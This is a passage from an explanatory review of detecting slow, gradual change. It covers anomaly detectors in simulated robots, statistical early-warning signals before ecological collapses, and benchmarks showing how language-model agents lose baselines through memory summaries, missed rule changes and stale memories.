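Accurate prediction didn't guarantee early detection. Hopper had the smallest prediction error but the highest threshold. Enlarging the world models reduced their errors but barely changed the thresholds, which Hong attributes to the Doubt Index measuring errors relative to their normal variation. The detector's settings predicted the threshold fairly well within a single robot, but one formula for all four robots explained only 45 percent of the variation in thresholds. A developer would therefore have to measure the threshold separately for each environment.

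Hong's experiment doesn't establish a rate below which erosion stays hidden forever. The runs allowed at most 700 steps of drift, and a fixed time limit alone produces a cut-off. By the delay formula, with noise of 1 and a = 0.0001, a detector needs more than 700 steps to detect any decline slower than about 0.0004 per step. Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but some of the drifts that the detectors missed might have triggered an alarm in a longer run.

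Hopper often fell before any alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so the drift didn't cause every fall. Still, an agent can fail from a disturbance that would have been easy to detect if the agent had survived longer. The short runs probably also help explain Hopper's high threshold, since a slow drift had little time to build up.

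### When normal readings change too

Hong reports that CUSUM had a false-alarm rate above 95 percent in this experiment even without drift, because the prediction error changes over the course of a normal run. The optimality results for CUSUM do not apply here because they assume that readings keep the same distribution until the change.

An agent's own recent past can be a misleading baseline. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including HalfCheetah and Ant. When they treated the later part of a normal run as if something had gone wrong, eight of the detectors appeared to distinguish it from the earlier part. The researchers therefore compared each step after a fault with the same step of a normal run. Similarly, a shop can compare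 this December's sales with those of earlier Decembers instead of with November's.

Mittag and colleagues also set each detector's threshold using separate normal runs. CUSUM then raised alarms on about 5 percent of normal steps, which can still mean many alarms over a long run. Its average delay was 182.5 steps, compared with 11.1 for the researchers' own detector, which scored each transition against what was normal at that step. CUSUM keeps a running total, which works well only if the quantity it tracks is steady during normal operation. Here it tracked the robots' raw readings, which vary widely as a robot moves.

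### Whether periodic drift is undetectable

Hong repeated the experiment with an error that followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps. No detector responded at any amplitude up to 0.5. Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring fundamentally cannot detect periodic drift, because positive and negative deviations cancel and the prediction error contains no information about them.

One weakness of the argument is that the two kinds of drift differ greatly in size for the same value of ε. Over 700 steps at ε = 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7, while the sine wave never exceeds 0.01. Hong reports that the steady drift increased the power of the prediction-error signal about 200-fold at this setting, whereas the sine wave left it near normal. A sine wave 700 times smaller would be hard to detect even if its deviations did not cancel.

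Squared errors do not cancel, because a deviation of −0.5 adds as much as one of +0.5. The choice of measure mattered in one test in *Trivium* (Chang, 2026), where a detector of squared errors registered a change in variance while a signal based on average errors stayed at its normal rate.

The sine wave's size alone doesn't explain why the detectors missed it at the largest amplitude. In HalfCheetah, the most sensitive settings of the Doubt Index detected steady drifts that ended at only about 0.2, well below the sine wave's peak of 0.5. Hong tried only six detector settings on the sine wave, and these may not have included the most sensitive ones. The detectors may also have missed it because the world model predicts each reading from the previous one, which already contains nearly the same error, so the comparison partly resembles one against a moving baseline. The Walker2d results are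 harder to explain. The detectors raised alarms in 12 to 44 percent of runs with almost no drift, yet Hong reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero under the sine wave.

In principle, periodic change is detectable. If the agent knows the shape of a sine wave with amplitude A, each reading adds on average

$$\frac{A^2}{4s^2}$$

of evidence, because the square of a sine wave averages one half. The total grows steadily, and when the amplitude equals the noise, about 37 readings are enough at a = 0.0001. *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes* (2019) describes Periodic-CUSUM, which stores a separate expected distribution for each phase of a cycle. The method is close to optimal when false alarms are rare and the new pattern is known. *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*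 (2023) addresses the case where the new pattern is unknown.

Other experiments with simulated robots also suggest that the limitation lies in the detector, not in the observations. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) added noise to the robots' observations, then made the noise at each step resemble the noise at the step before, without making it larger. In most tests, a detector based on one-step prediction errors did little better than chance. A detector that examined patterns over ten steps usually found the change, and with CUSUM added, it raised an alarm within about 10 to 40 steps in two of the three robot tasks.

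### False readings and a changing world

Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what an agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how its environment works. Hong's drift was sensory because the robot's body and the ground stayed the same, although the robot moved differently once it acted on false readings. In a declining fishery, the surveys may be accurate while the stock itself shrinks. An agent managing that fishery should catch less, rather than correct its readings as it would with a faulty sensor.

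Both problems involve detecting a small trend in noise, so the delay formula applies to both. But they can affect prediction errors differently. A false velocity may contradict a robot's other readings. In a declining fishery, a smaller stock and longer hours at sea are consistent with each other, and a model that uses this week's data to predict next week's may stay accurate throughout the decline.

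*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared faults of both kinds in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It tested eight detectors on 20 runs for each fault. Each run continued for 334 steps after the fault began, and a run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps. The last column below gives the delay of the detector that was best at scoring faulty steps above normal ones.

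| Fault | Shortest average delay in steps | Average delay of the best-scoring detector |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor readings | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings that arrive several steps late | 73 | 323 |
| Sudden change in how far the craft moves per step | 27 | 297 |
| The same change introduced over 200 steps | 81 | 326 |

The gradual change in the craft's movement took three times as long to detect as the sudden one, and both took far longer than sensor noise. But late readings were also hard to detect, even though they are a sensor fault. Each is a real reading from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal on its own. The plausibility of the readings therefore explains the long delays better than whether the change was in the sensors or in the world. Slow erosion also produces plausible readings, so an agent would probably take longer to detect it than results for obvious sensor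 faults suggest.

For the gradual change, the best-scoring detector gave a faulty step a higher score than the same step of a normal run about 87 percent of the time. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score in a set of normal runs, so it still took 326 steps to raise an alarm. This threshold kept false alarms rare, but in most runs the alarm came too late or not at all.

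## Statistical warning signs before a collapse

All of these detectors look for a change in the readings themselves, usually in their average. That gives an agent little warning in the lake, where the phosphorus in the water rises by only about a tenth before it jumps. Ecologists have therefore tried to judge how close a system is to a tipping point from how it recovers after small disturbances. Systems recover more slowly as they near certain tipping points, which is called critical slowing down. An early-warning signal is a statistic meant to show that a tipping point is near. The two most common, variance and autocorrelation, both measure critical slowing down indirectly. An agent could compute them without knowing where the tipping point is or what is pushing the system towards it.

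### Why variance and autocorrelation rise

Let x be a stock's distance from its resting level. The simplest model of its ups and downs is

$$dx = -k\,x\,dt + s\,dW$$

The first term pulls x back towards zero, and the recovery rate k sets how strongly. The second term adds random shocks of size s. Over an interval Δt, the pull shrinks a deviation by a factor of exp(−kΔt) on average. This factor is also the correlation between one reading and the next, the lag-1 autocorrelation. Each year the shocks add s² to the variance, and the pull removes 2k times the current variance. The two balance at

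$$\text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{2k}$$

If k falls, both statistics rise because disturbances last longer. Successive readings then resemble each other more, and new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded.

In the fishery, where the largest sustainable catch is 10 units a year, a constant catch H gives a recovery rate of

$$k = 2\sqrt{0.004\,(10-H)}$$

| Catch per year | Resting stock | Recovery rate k | Recovery time 1/k | Yearly autocorrelation | Variance (catch of 8 = 1) |
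|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 0.18 | 5.6 years | 0.84 | 1 |
| 9 | 66 | 0.13 | 7.9 years | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 9.6 | 60 | 0.08 | 12.5 years | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 55 | 0.04 | 25 years | 0.96 | 4.5 |

Because of the square root, most of the slowing comes late. When the catch reaches 9, halfway from 8 to the limit of 10, k has fallen by only about 30 percent. At a catch of 9.9, the stock declines to zero if it drops below 45. At a catch of 10, this threshold and the resting level meet at 50, and above 10 neither exists. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Very different systems obey roughly the same equation near a fold, so ecologists had reason to hope that the same statistics would work in lakes, fisheries and climates.

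The statistics add little in this fishery. The recovery rate is 0.008 times the amount by which the resting stock exceeds 50, so an agent that can survey the stock and knows that growth peaks at 50 can judge the danger from the average stock. The statistics are more useful in the lake. The water's recovery rate is about 0.64 a year when the mud holds 400 grams of phosphorus, and about 0.06 at 780 grams, just before the tipping point. The variance therefore rises about tenfold and the yearly autocorrelation rises from 0.53 to 0.94, while the average rises by only a tenth.

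### How long a record the agent needs

An agent has to estimate these statistics from a limited record, and the estimates get worse as recovery slows. With n yearly readings, an estimated autocorrelation φ has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). The agent would need nearly a century of readings at each catch for the difference between 0.84 and 0.96 to reach two standard errors. The variance is no easier to estimate. At a catch of 9.9, a hundred yearly readings contain about as much information about the variance as four independent ones, because each reading mostly repeats the last.

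Surveying every month would hardly help, since the stock barely changes in a month. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) explain in *No warning for slow transitions* that a record has to be long compared with the system's recovery time. In their example, a standing person corrects their balance in about a third of a second, so half a minute covers about 90 recoveries. In the fishery, 90 recoveries at a catch of 9.9 would take more than 2,000 years.

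Survey error weakens the signal further. Suppose the true stock has a standard deviation of 2 units at a catch of 8, and the survey error has a standard deviation of 6 units. When the catch rises to 9.9, the true stock's variance grows to 4.5 times its earlier value, but the variance of the survey readings rises by only about a third, and their autocorrelation rises from 0.08 to 0.32. The average stock falls by 17 units, almost three times the survey error, and CUSUM would catch this drop within a few readings.

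### Experiments in which the signal appeared

Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that certain patterns may forecast sudden shifts in a wide variety of systems. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews the experiments that followed. In the most convincing ones, researchers drove a population towards a threshold they already had good reason to expect. Dai and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation rose near the critical density in yeast, which grows poorly when its cells are too sparse. Veraart and colleagues found that cyanobacteria recovered more slowly and showed rising autocorrelation as they approached a collapse.

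Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in Wisconsin. They gradually added predatory fish until the food web shifted, and used a neighbouring lake as a control. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reports that variance and autocorrelation increased as the shift approached. It also describes a lake sediment record in which Wang and colleagues found "flickering", meaning that the lake began switching between clear and murky conditions years before that lake stayed murky.

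Researchers have measured critical slowing down in living systems, but they had frequent samples, replicates or a control, and a known threshold. An agent in charge of one fishery or one business usually has a single short record and doesn't know whether a threshold exists.

### False alarms

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested how often the warning signals would be wrong. They used three records: a simulated population with a rising death rate, a laboratory population of water fleas heading for a crash, and an ice-core record from before a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and ran each model 500 times. They checked how well a rising trend in variance separated the two sets of runs. They also tried a likelihood method, which compares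 how probable the readings are under each model. The table gives the share of approaching crashes that each method detected when 5 percent of the stable runs also triggered an alarm.

| Record | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by the likelihood method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance was about as likely to raise an alarm in a stable system as in one approaching collapse. Setting the alarm to catch 90 percent of crashes would also trigger it in 49 to 93 percent of stable runs. The test conditions were favourable, since the simulated crashes were exactly the kind the theory describes. The likelihood method did better in every case, but it has to assume that any collapse would be a fold bifurcation.

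The value of an alarm also depends on how common collapses are. If one system in ten is approaching collapse, an alarm from rising variance would be right about 36 percent of the time at the rates for the simulated population. At the rates for the water fleas, it would be right 10 percent of the time, which is no better than picking a system at random.

Testing warning signals on past collapses can make them look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept every condition constant, so nothing was pushing the population closer to a tipping point, but in 266 runs it collapsed by chance. In those runs, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before the collapse than in the simulations as a whole. A population can cross the threshold by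 chance only through a quick string of losses, which raises autocorrelation by making successive readings more alike and raises variance by spreading the readings out.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. A researcher makes a similar mistake by studying only famous collapses, finding rising variance before many of them, and concluding that rising variance predicts collapse. The remedy is to include systems that survived. None of the 266 fitted models in this test indicated an approaching fold, though Boettiger and Hastings warn that the bias can affect fitted models too.

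### Lakes and markets

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, most of them decades long. Treating each lake's plant and animal plankton separately gave 18 cases. Only four met the study's criteria for a critical transition, an abrupt shift across a fold. Other cases showed abrupt changes that did not match a threshold in temperature and nutrients.

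O'Brien and colleagues then prepared the data to give each type of signal its best chance of predicting the transitions. Most signals still did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than methods that followed one. Lakes are the textbook example of tipping points, so this result is stronger evidence against the signals than a failure in an unfamiliar system would be. But part of the failure may be due to short records, which had a median length of 17 years after the team removed everything from the transition onwards.

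Financial markets have far denser records, but the signals are hard to interpret there for a different reason. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examines seven cascades in cryptocurrency markets, in which falling prices forced traders to sell and pushed prices down further. Variance rose before essentially every cascade, but it also rose during ordinary trading. Autocorrelation rose in different quantities in different cascades, so a trader could not have known beforehand which quantity to watch. An agent running a business may face the same problem, since sales and prices also go through calm and turbulent periods unrelated to a tipping point.

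### Collapses that give no signal

Some collapses involve no loss of stability. A drought, a sudden jump in fishing, or a run of ordinary bad luck can push a healthy fish stock over its threshold without recovery slowing down beforehand. Some systems also drift in a temporary pattern for a long time and then change suddenly, even though their environment has not changed.

Other collapses follow from a gradual change but don't show the expected pattern. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a prey population that fluctuates chaotically, in which the variance falls before extinction. They also describe landscapes where a collapse starts in one place and spreads, so the whole landscape can tip while each patch is still far from its own tipping point.

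Even near a fold, the warning signal may be missing from the measured quantity. In a model of young fish, adult fish and their predators, Boerlijst and colleagues found the signal only in the numbers of young fish, and only when the random disturbances affected the young fish alone. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) explains that, in general, a system with many variables weakens in one direction, and stable fluctuations in the others can hide the change. For example, an agent that tracks total sales could miss slower recovery in one group of customers.

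These warning signs can also be false alarms. A system can recover from disturbances more slowly for a while during a smooth change with no threshold, and variance and autocorrelation then rise just as they would before a collapse.

The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Van der Bolt and colleagues simulated four systems with tipping points, one of them an overharvested stock, and made them respond up to ten times more slowly. They always used the last 2,500 readings before the shift. Slower systems showed weaker trends in the warning signals, and more of their runs had no significant trend. In the overharvested stock, raising the harvesting pressure faster had the same effect.

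Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, found the same in a physical experiment. They blew air through a metre-long duct past an electrically heated mesh. When they raised the power in small steps and let the air settle each time, the air began to oscillate violently at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage continuously at different speeds. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only at about the same time as they did. The faster the voltage increased, the less warning autocorrelation gave, and at very high speeds there might be no time to react. They recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second, far more often than any survey of fish or customers could collect data.

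The fishery with a fixed catch of 10.5 changes fast. At that catch the stock has no resting level, so the agent never approaches the tipping point gradually. With 60 units of fish, small deviations still shrink at a rate of 0.08 a year. By year 16, when 50 units remain, they no longer shrink. The approach takes little more than one recovery time of 12.5 years, which is far too short to measure a trend in autocorrelation.

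### Ten beehives

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues asked whether honeybee colonies should in theory show critical slowing down, how much data is needed to detect it, and whether it distinguishes colonies that die from those that survive.

One study began with three published models of a bee colony. In each, the colony shrinks as more foraging bees die and reaches zero at a critical death rate. The decline is smooth (a transcritical bifurcation), unlike the sudden drop at a fold, but recovery from disturbances still slows before the colony reaches zero. The study simulated the simplest model at ten death rates and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. A year of data per death rate showed no lasting significant trend, however frequent the sampling.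 Detecting one took about 1,600 days of data per death rate, with samples taken more often than every 100 days. A real colony would therefore have to pass through the ten death rates over more than 40 years.

The records for the field test came from northern Italy in 2018, where researchers had set up two apiaries of five hives each, four kilometres apart. They treated one group against *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite, and left the other to become infested. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five infested ones collapsed. From August to November, a probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. Strong colonies hold the hive at about 35 °C in summer, so temperature stood in for colony strength, which the researchers could measure directly only about once a month.

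Proverbio and colleagues removed slow trends from the temperatures and recalculated each statistic over time, using only the data available at each date. They then scored each hive by how steadily the statistic had been rising or, for mean temperature, falling. They judged the scores by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of collapses caught against the share of false alarms for every possible alarm threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that survivors tended to score higher.

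| Statistic | AUC with daily averages | AUC with 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | – | 0.48 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. Mean temperature was the best warning sign. This fits the models, in which the average falls steadily until collapse.

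The ranking is uncertain. Four collapses and six survivors make only 24 possible pairs, and if each hive counts once, an AUC from so few hives has a standard error of about 0.2. Even 0.66 is within one standard error of 0.5, the value expected by chance. Proverbio and colleagues also looked at when the mean would have raised an alarm at its best threshold. With daily averages, the alarm went off in all six surviving hives but only two of the four that collapsed. With the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten. They suggest that an unreliable alert a month early could still help a beekeeper, but a beekeeper can't use an alarm that goes off in every hive to decide which ones to treat.

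Several things made the warning signals less reliable. All the hives cooled in autumn, healthy or not. In some, the temperature stayed level for months while the number of bees fell. The random variation in temperature was already strongly autocorrelated, which left less room for autocorrelation to rise further. Some of the sharpest changes in variance and autocorrelation in the 20-minute data coincided with researchers handling the sensors. Such problems are common when people monitor something important through something easy to measure, and an agent that infers customers' trust from their response times would face similar ones.

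### Machine-learned signals

Researchers can train a neural network on many simulated time series, some of which lead to a tipping point, and have it estimate the probability of a transition in new data, rather than choosing a statistic in advance. One such model, EWSNet, performed poorly in O'Brien and colleagues' test on the nine lakes. They note that earlier tests of such methods had relied mostly on simulations and a few hand-picked real collapses. That kind of evidence is open to the prosecutor's fallacy.

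Proverbio and colleagues did not test machine learning on their hives, but they would expect difficulties. Many of these models learn from simulations built on the standard assumptions about slowing down and noise, which hive temperatures don't fit, and the models also need tuning to each system. They think richer data would be needed to find out whether machine learning can do better. A trained network may well extract more from a record than variance does, as the likelihood method did with the ice core, but it cannot recover information that a short record of the wrong quantity doesn't contain.

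### Communities of agents

Researchers have also begun to apply these statistics to groups of AI agents, where in theory they should also work. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) models components that coordinate with one another and shows that the variance and autocorrelation of their disagreement rise as coordination nears breakdown.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measured autocorrelation in simulated communities of agents built on the language model GPT-4o. Each day, every agent chooses a factory to work in and receives a share of its output. It must consume about one unit of resources a day or drop out. Agents can also talk, give resources away, attack each other and enlarge the population. Zhang and colleagues used instructions to remove one value, such as benevolence, from half of the agents, then examined how the population varied in the runs that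 did not collapse. The recovery times below follow from the formula exp(−kΔt).

| Community | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| No value removed | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence removed | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Power removed | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Tradition removed | 0.958 | 23 days |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that communities without benevolence or power are closer to a tipping point, and that those without tradition are further from one. They also estimated how far the stable population lies above the level below which a community collapses, and this second measure gave the same ranking. The gap was 19 agents with no value removed, 5.4 without benevolence, 11.2 without power and 21.4 without tradition. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because both measures come from the same simulations. The communities started with 3 to 33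 agents, and a slow drift from those starting sizes may also have raised the autocorrelation.

This statistic compares finished experiments. It did not warn of a collapse in progress, and the agents never saw it. A direct test would compare runs that later collapsed with runs that survived, using only data from before the collapse, as Proverbio and colleagues did with the hives. Simulated communities suit such a test better than lakes because researchers can rerun them hundreds of times and avoid selecting only the collapses.

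Monitoring a large community may not require recording every member. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of 43 to 217 linked oscillators that suddenly synchronize as the links between them strengthen. By two measures, three to five well-chosen oscillators gave nearly as good a warning as the whole network. But choosing them well required observing every oscillator once, and oscillators are much simpler than language-model agents.

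Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which the agents can compute such signals and act on them. Any agent that can write code could compute them easily, but its own behaviour would complicate the result. Suppose the agent in the fishery catches 9.9 units a year, but takes 0.1 less for every unit the stock is below its resting level and 0.1 more for every unit above it. This raises the recovery rate from 0.04 to 0.14. The yearly autocorrelation drops from 0.96 to 0.87, and the variance falls by about 70 percent. The stock is safer while the agent keeps adjusting, but the statistics now describe the fish and the agent together. If the agent later returns to a fixed catch, the recovery time is 25 years again, and this can't be seen in the statistics from the years of adjustment.

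## What an agent remembers and when it checks again

All the statistics in the last two sections require a record of earlier readings, which a language-model agent does not automatically keep. The model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The model's next action depends only on what it learned in training and what is in the window.

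A job that runs for months produces more text than fits in the window. Some agent programs delete the oldest text, while others have the model summarise it first. An agent may also keep a memory file, which it updates as it works and rereads at the start of each session. If the file grows too long to reread, the program can use retrieval, which means storing many separate entries, searching for those that best match the current task, and copying only those into the window.

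An agent can lose track of a baseline whether it relies on summaries, memory files or retrieval. A summary may leave out the early figures. A memory file contains only what the agent thought worth recording, often before it could know which quantities would matter. A retrieval system can keep every old survey, but an agent with no reason to suspect a decline is unlikely to search for one from ten years ago.

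Keeping the whole conversation in the context window can reduce accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on 100-turn conversations in which they had to track a changing quantity, such as a budget or warehouse stock. When the models saw the full conversation, including their own earlier mistakes, accuracy fell from about 60 percent to 10 percent within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. When a short statement of the current state replaced the conversation, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But a separate program computed that statement, so it was always correct, which a model's own summary may not be. The statement also included no baseline to compare the current state against.

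### A decline that becomes normal

In an invented example, a fishing agent keeps one line about its catch in a memory file and rewrites it every five years, using only the previous line and the latest figure. The stock declines as it did in the earlier fishery with a fixed catch of 10.5 units a year, and the catch per day at sea is proportional to the stock.

| Year | Catch per day at sea (tonnes) | The agent's rewritten note |
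|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | Catch is 6.0 tonnes a day. |
| 5 | 5.6 | Catch is about 6 tonnes a day, slightly less this year. |
| 10 | 5.3 | Catch varies between about 5 and 6 tonnes a day. |
| 15 | 5.1 | Catch is normally a little over 5 tonnes a day. |
| 20 | 4.8 | Catch is steady at about 5 tonnes a day. |
| 25 | 4.5 | Catch is normally 4.5 to 5 tonnes a day. |
| 30 | 4.2 | Catch is within its normal range of 4 to 5 tonnes a day. |

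No single rewrite is badly wrong, because each figure is at most about 7 percent below the one before. But by year 30 the catch per day has fallen by 30 percent, and the agent has only three years left when a small cut would save the stock. Rewriting has replaced a fixed baseline with a moving one, which makes a slow decline much harder to detect. Keeping the original line and adding each new figure below it would have produced a record only seven lines long.

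*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar made-up case in which rewriting exaggerates a fact instead of smoothing it away. The agent's memory that a user likes mildly spicy food becomes a memory that the user likes spicy food, then that the user loves very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Neither example shows how often real agents do this.

### Shifting baselines in people

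In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the same process in people and called it shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation begins, the stocks are smaller, and that level becomes the new baseline.

Pauly argued his point in a short essay without measurements, but other researchers have since measured the effect. In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported on interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing grounds as the youngest. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as the youngest had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised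 that large fish had once been common.

One person's baseline can also move within a few years. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) compared local temperatures in the United States with more than 2 billion social media posts. People commented less on unusual temperatures once they had experienced them repeatedly, and their idea of normal seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. But the mood of their posts in such weather stayed just as negative, so they had not become used to its effects.

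An agent that passes notes between sessions is more like a series of generations than one person with a fading memory, especially if its context is cleared at intervals, as in some business simulations. The model in each new session has no experience of earlier conditions, only the previous session's notes. Unlike a young fisher, however, it could read forty years of logbooks in a few minutes if someone had kept them.

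### Noticing an unannounced change

Language models can be very good at noticing a change when the feedback is clear. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a psychological test, players match cards by a hidden rule that switches without notice. They learn after every card whether they were right, so a new rule quickly produces a run of errors. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it tested scored significantly higher than people on this task.

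*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Each of its 256 scenarios gives the agent a job such as scheduling production. For each case, the agent sees eight numbers and picks one of four actions, from leaving things alone to intervening strongly. A hidden rule determines the best action from only three of those numbers. The agent works through 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can make up test cases and see how well every action would do on them.

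After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant numbers stops mattering, another number takes its place, and one of the remaining two reverses its effect on the decision. The program removes earlier cases and choices from the agent's context but leaves the agent's scores and the results of tests the agent ran. The agent can therefore detect the change by seeing its scores drop or by repeating an old test and getting a different result.

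The agent describes the rule just before the change and again at the end. The change-recognition score measures how well the differences between these descriptions match the real changes, and reaches 100 only if the agent identifies every real change and adds no false ones. Accuracy runs from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones.

| Model | Change recognition | Accuracy | Same description before and after |
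|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7 | 67.3 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6 | 61.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5 | 52.9 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 | 37.7 | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 12.3 | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3 | 20.6 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0 | 35.1 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 8.1 | 33% |

A low recognition score doesn't prove that an agent noticed nothing, because it may have seen its scores fall and blamed the wrong cause, or it may never have understood the original rule. The agents gave an unchanged description in 36 percent of scenarios, which is more direct evidence that they missed the change. Six of the models had been doing clearly better than chance, and their accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

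Wang and colleagues ran two easier versions with every model except Gemini. Keeping the rule the same raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average, and leaving earlier cases in view raised it by 10.3. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points when the rule stayed the same, but GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. Sol may have made up for the rule change by running more test cases, since it ran 99 per scenario when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't.

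Keeping the earlier cases in view improved the agents' decisions but did not help them recognise what had changed. The seven models' average recognition score fell from 22.6 to 20.7, and six of the seven repeated fewer of their old tests. A longer record does little to help an agent detect change if the agent doesn't compare the older parts with the newer ones.

Even a direct comparison may not correct an agent's outdated belief. In one production scenario, rising output on a line was at first a reason for milder action, then became a reason for stronger action. After the change, GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in the output trend. The results contradicted its old belief, but it still held that belief at the end. Across all eight models, agents correctly identified 34 percent of the additions and removals of relevant numbers but only 11 percent of reversals like this one.

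The rule in AdaExploreBench changes abruptly between two batches, so the benchmark tests whether agents notice a sudden change, not a slow one. Gradual erosion would not cause a sudden 27-point drop that prompts an agent to check again.

### Memories that are no longer true

An agent may also receive information that undermines an old memory and fail to connect the two. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about users of a personal assistant. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions having broken a leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but it makes it unlikely that the user will cycle to work in the next few weeks. In others, the new information concerns the same thing as the old, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. Chao and colleagues hid the two remarks among unrelated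 conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total.

They asked three kinds of question about each scenario:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that takes the old fact for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day
- an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commuting plan for this week

The table gives the share of acceptable answers for selected systems, all built on models from early 2026 or earlier. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

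| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37% | 1% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually identified the old fact as outdated when asked directly, but it seldom flagged the error when a request assumed the fact was still true. This matters for erosion because ordinary instructions often assume an old baseline, as when a manager tells an agent to plan next season's fishing "as usual."

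Missing information explains only part of the failures. LightMem retrieved the new remark for 77.5 percent of the direct questions, but even when it did, 56 percent of its answers were wrong. It also rarely corrected its records when new information came in. It found the matching old entry in about 60 percent of cases but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries for updating.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem on another benchmark, where the model always received the evidence it needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed only 36 of 306 questions, but 16 of those failures came from using an outdated state.

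An outdated fact can do more harm than an irrelevant one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen models by giving them four statements, one of which contained the current answer to a question. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were irrelevant. Replacing one irrelevant statement with an outdated answer reduced accuracy to 45 percent for one model and 88 percent for the other, even though the instructions explained that newer statements override older ones. The outdated answers often matched real-world knowledge while the new ones contradicted it, which may have made the models more likely to choose the outdated ones.

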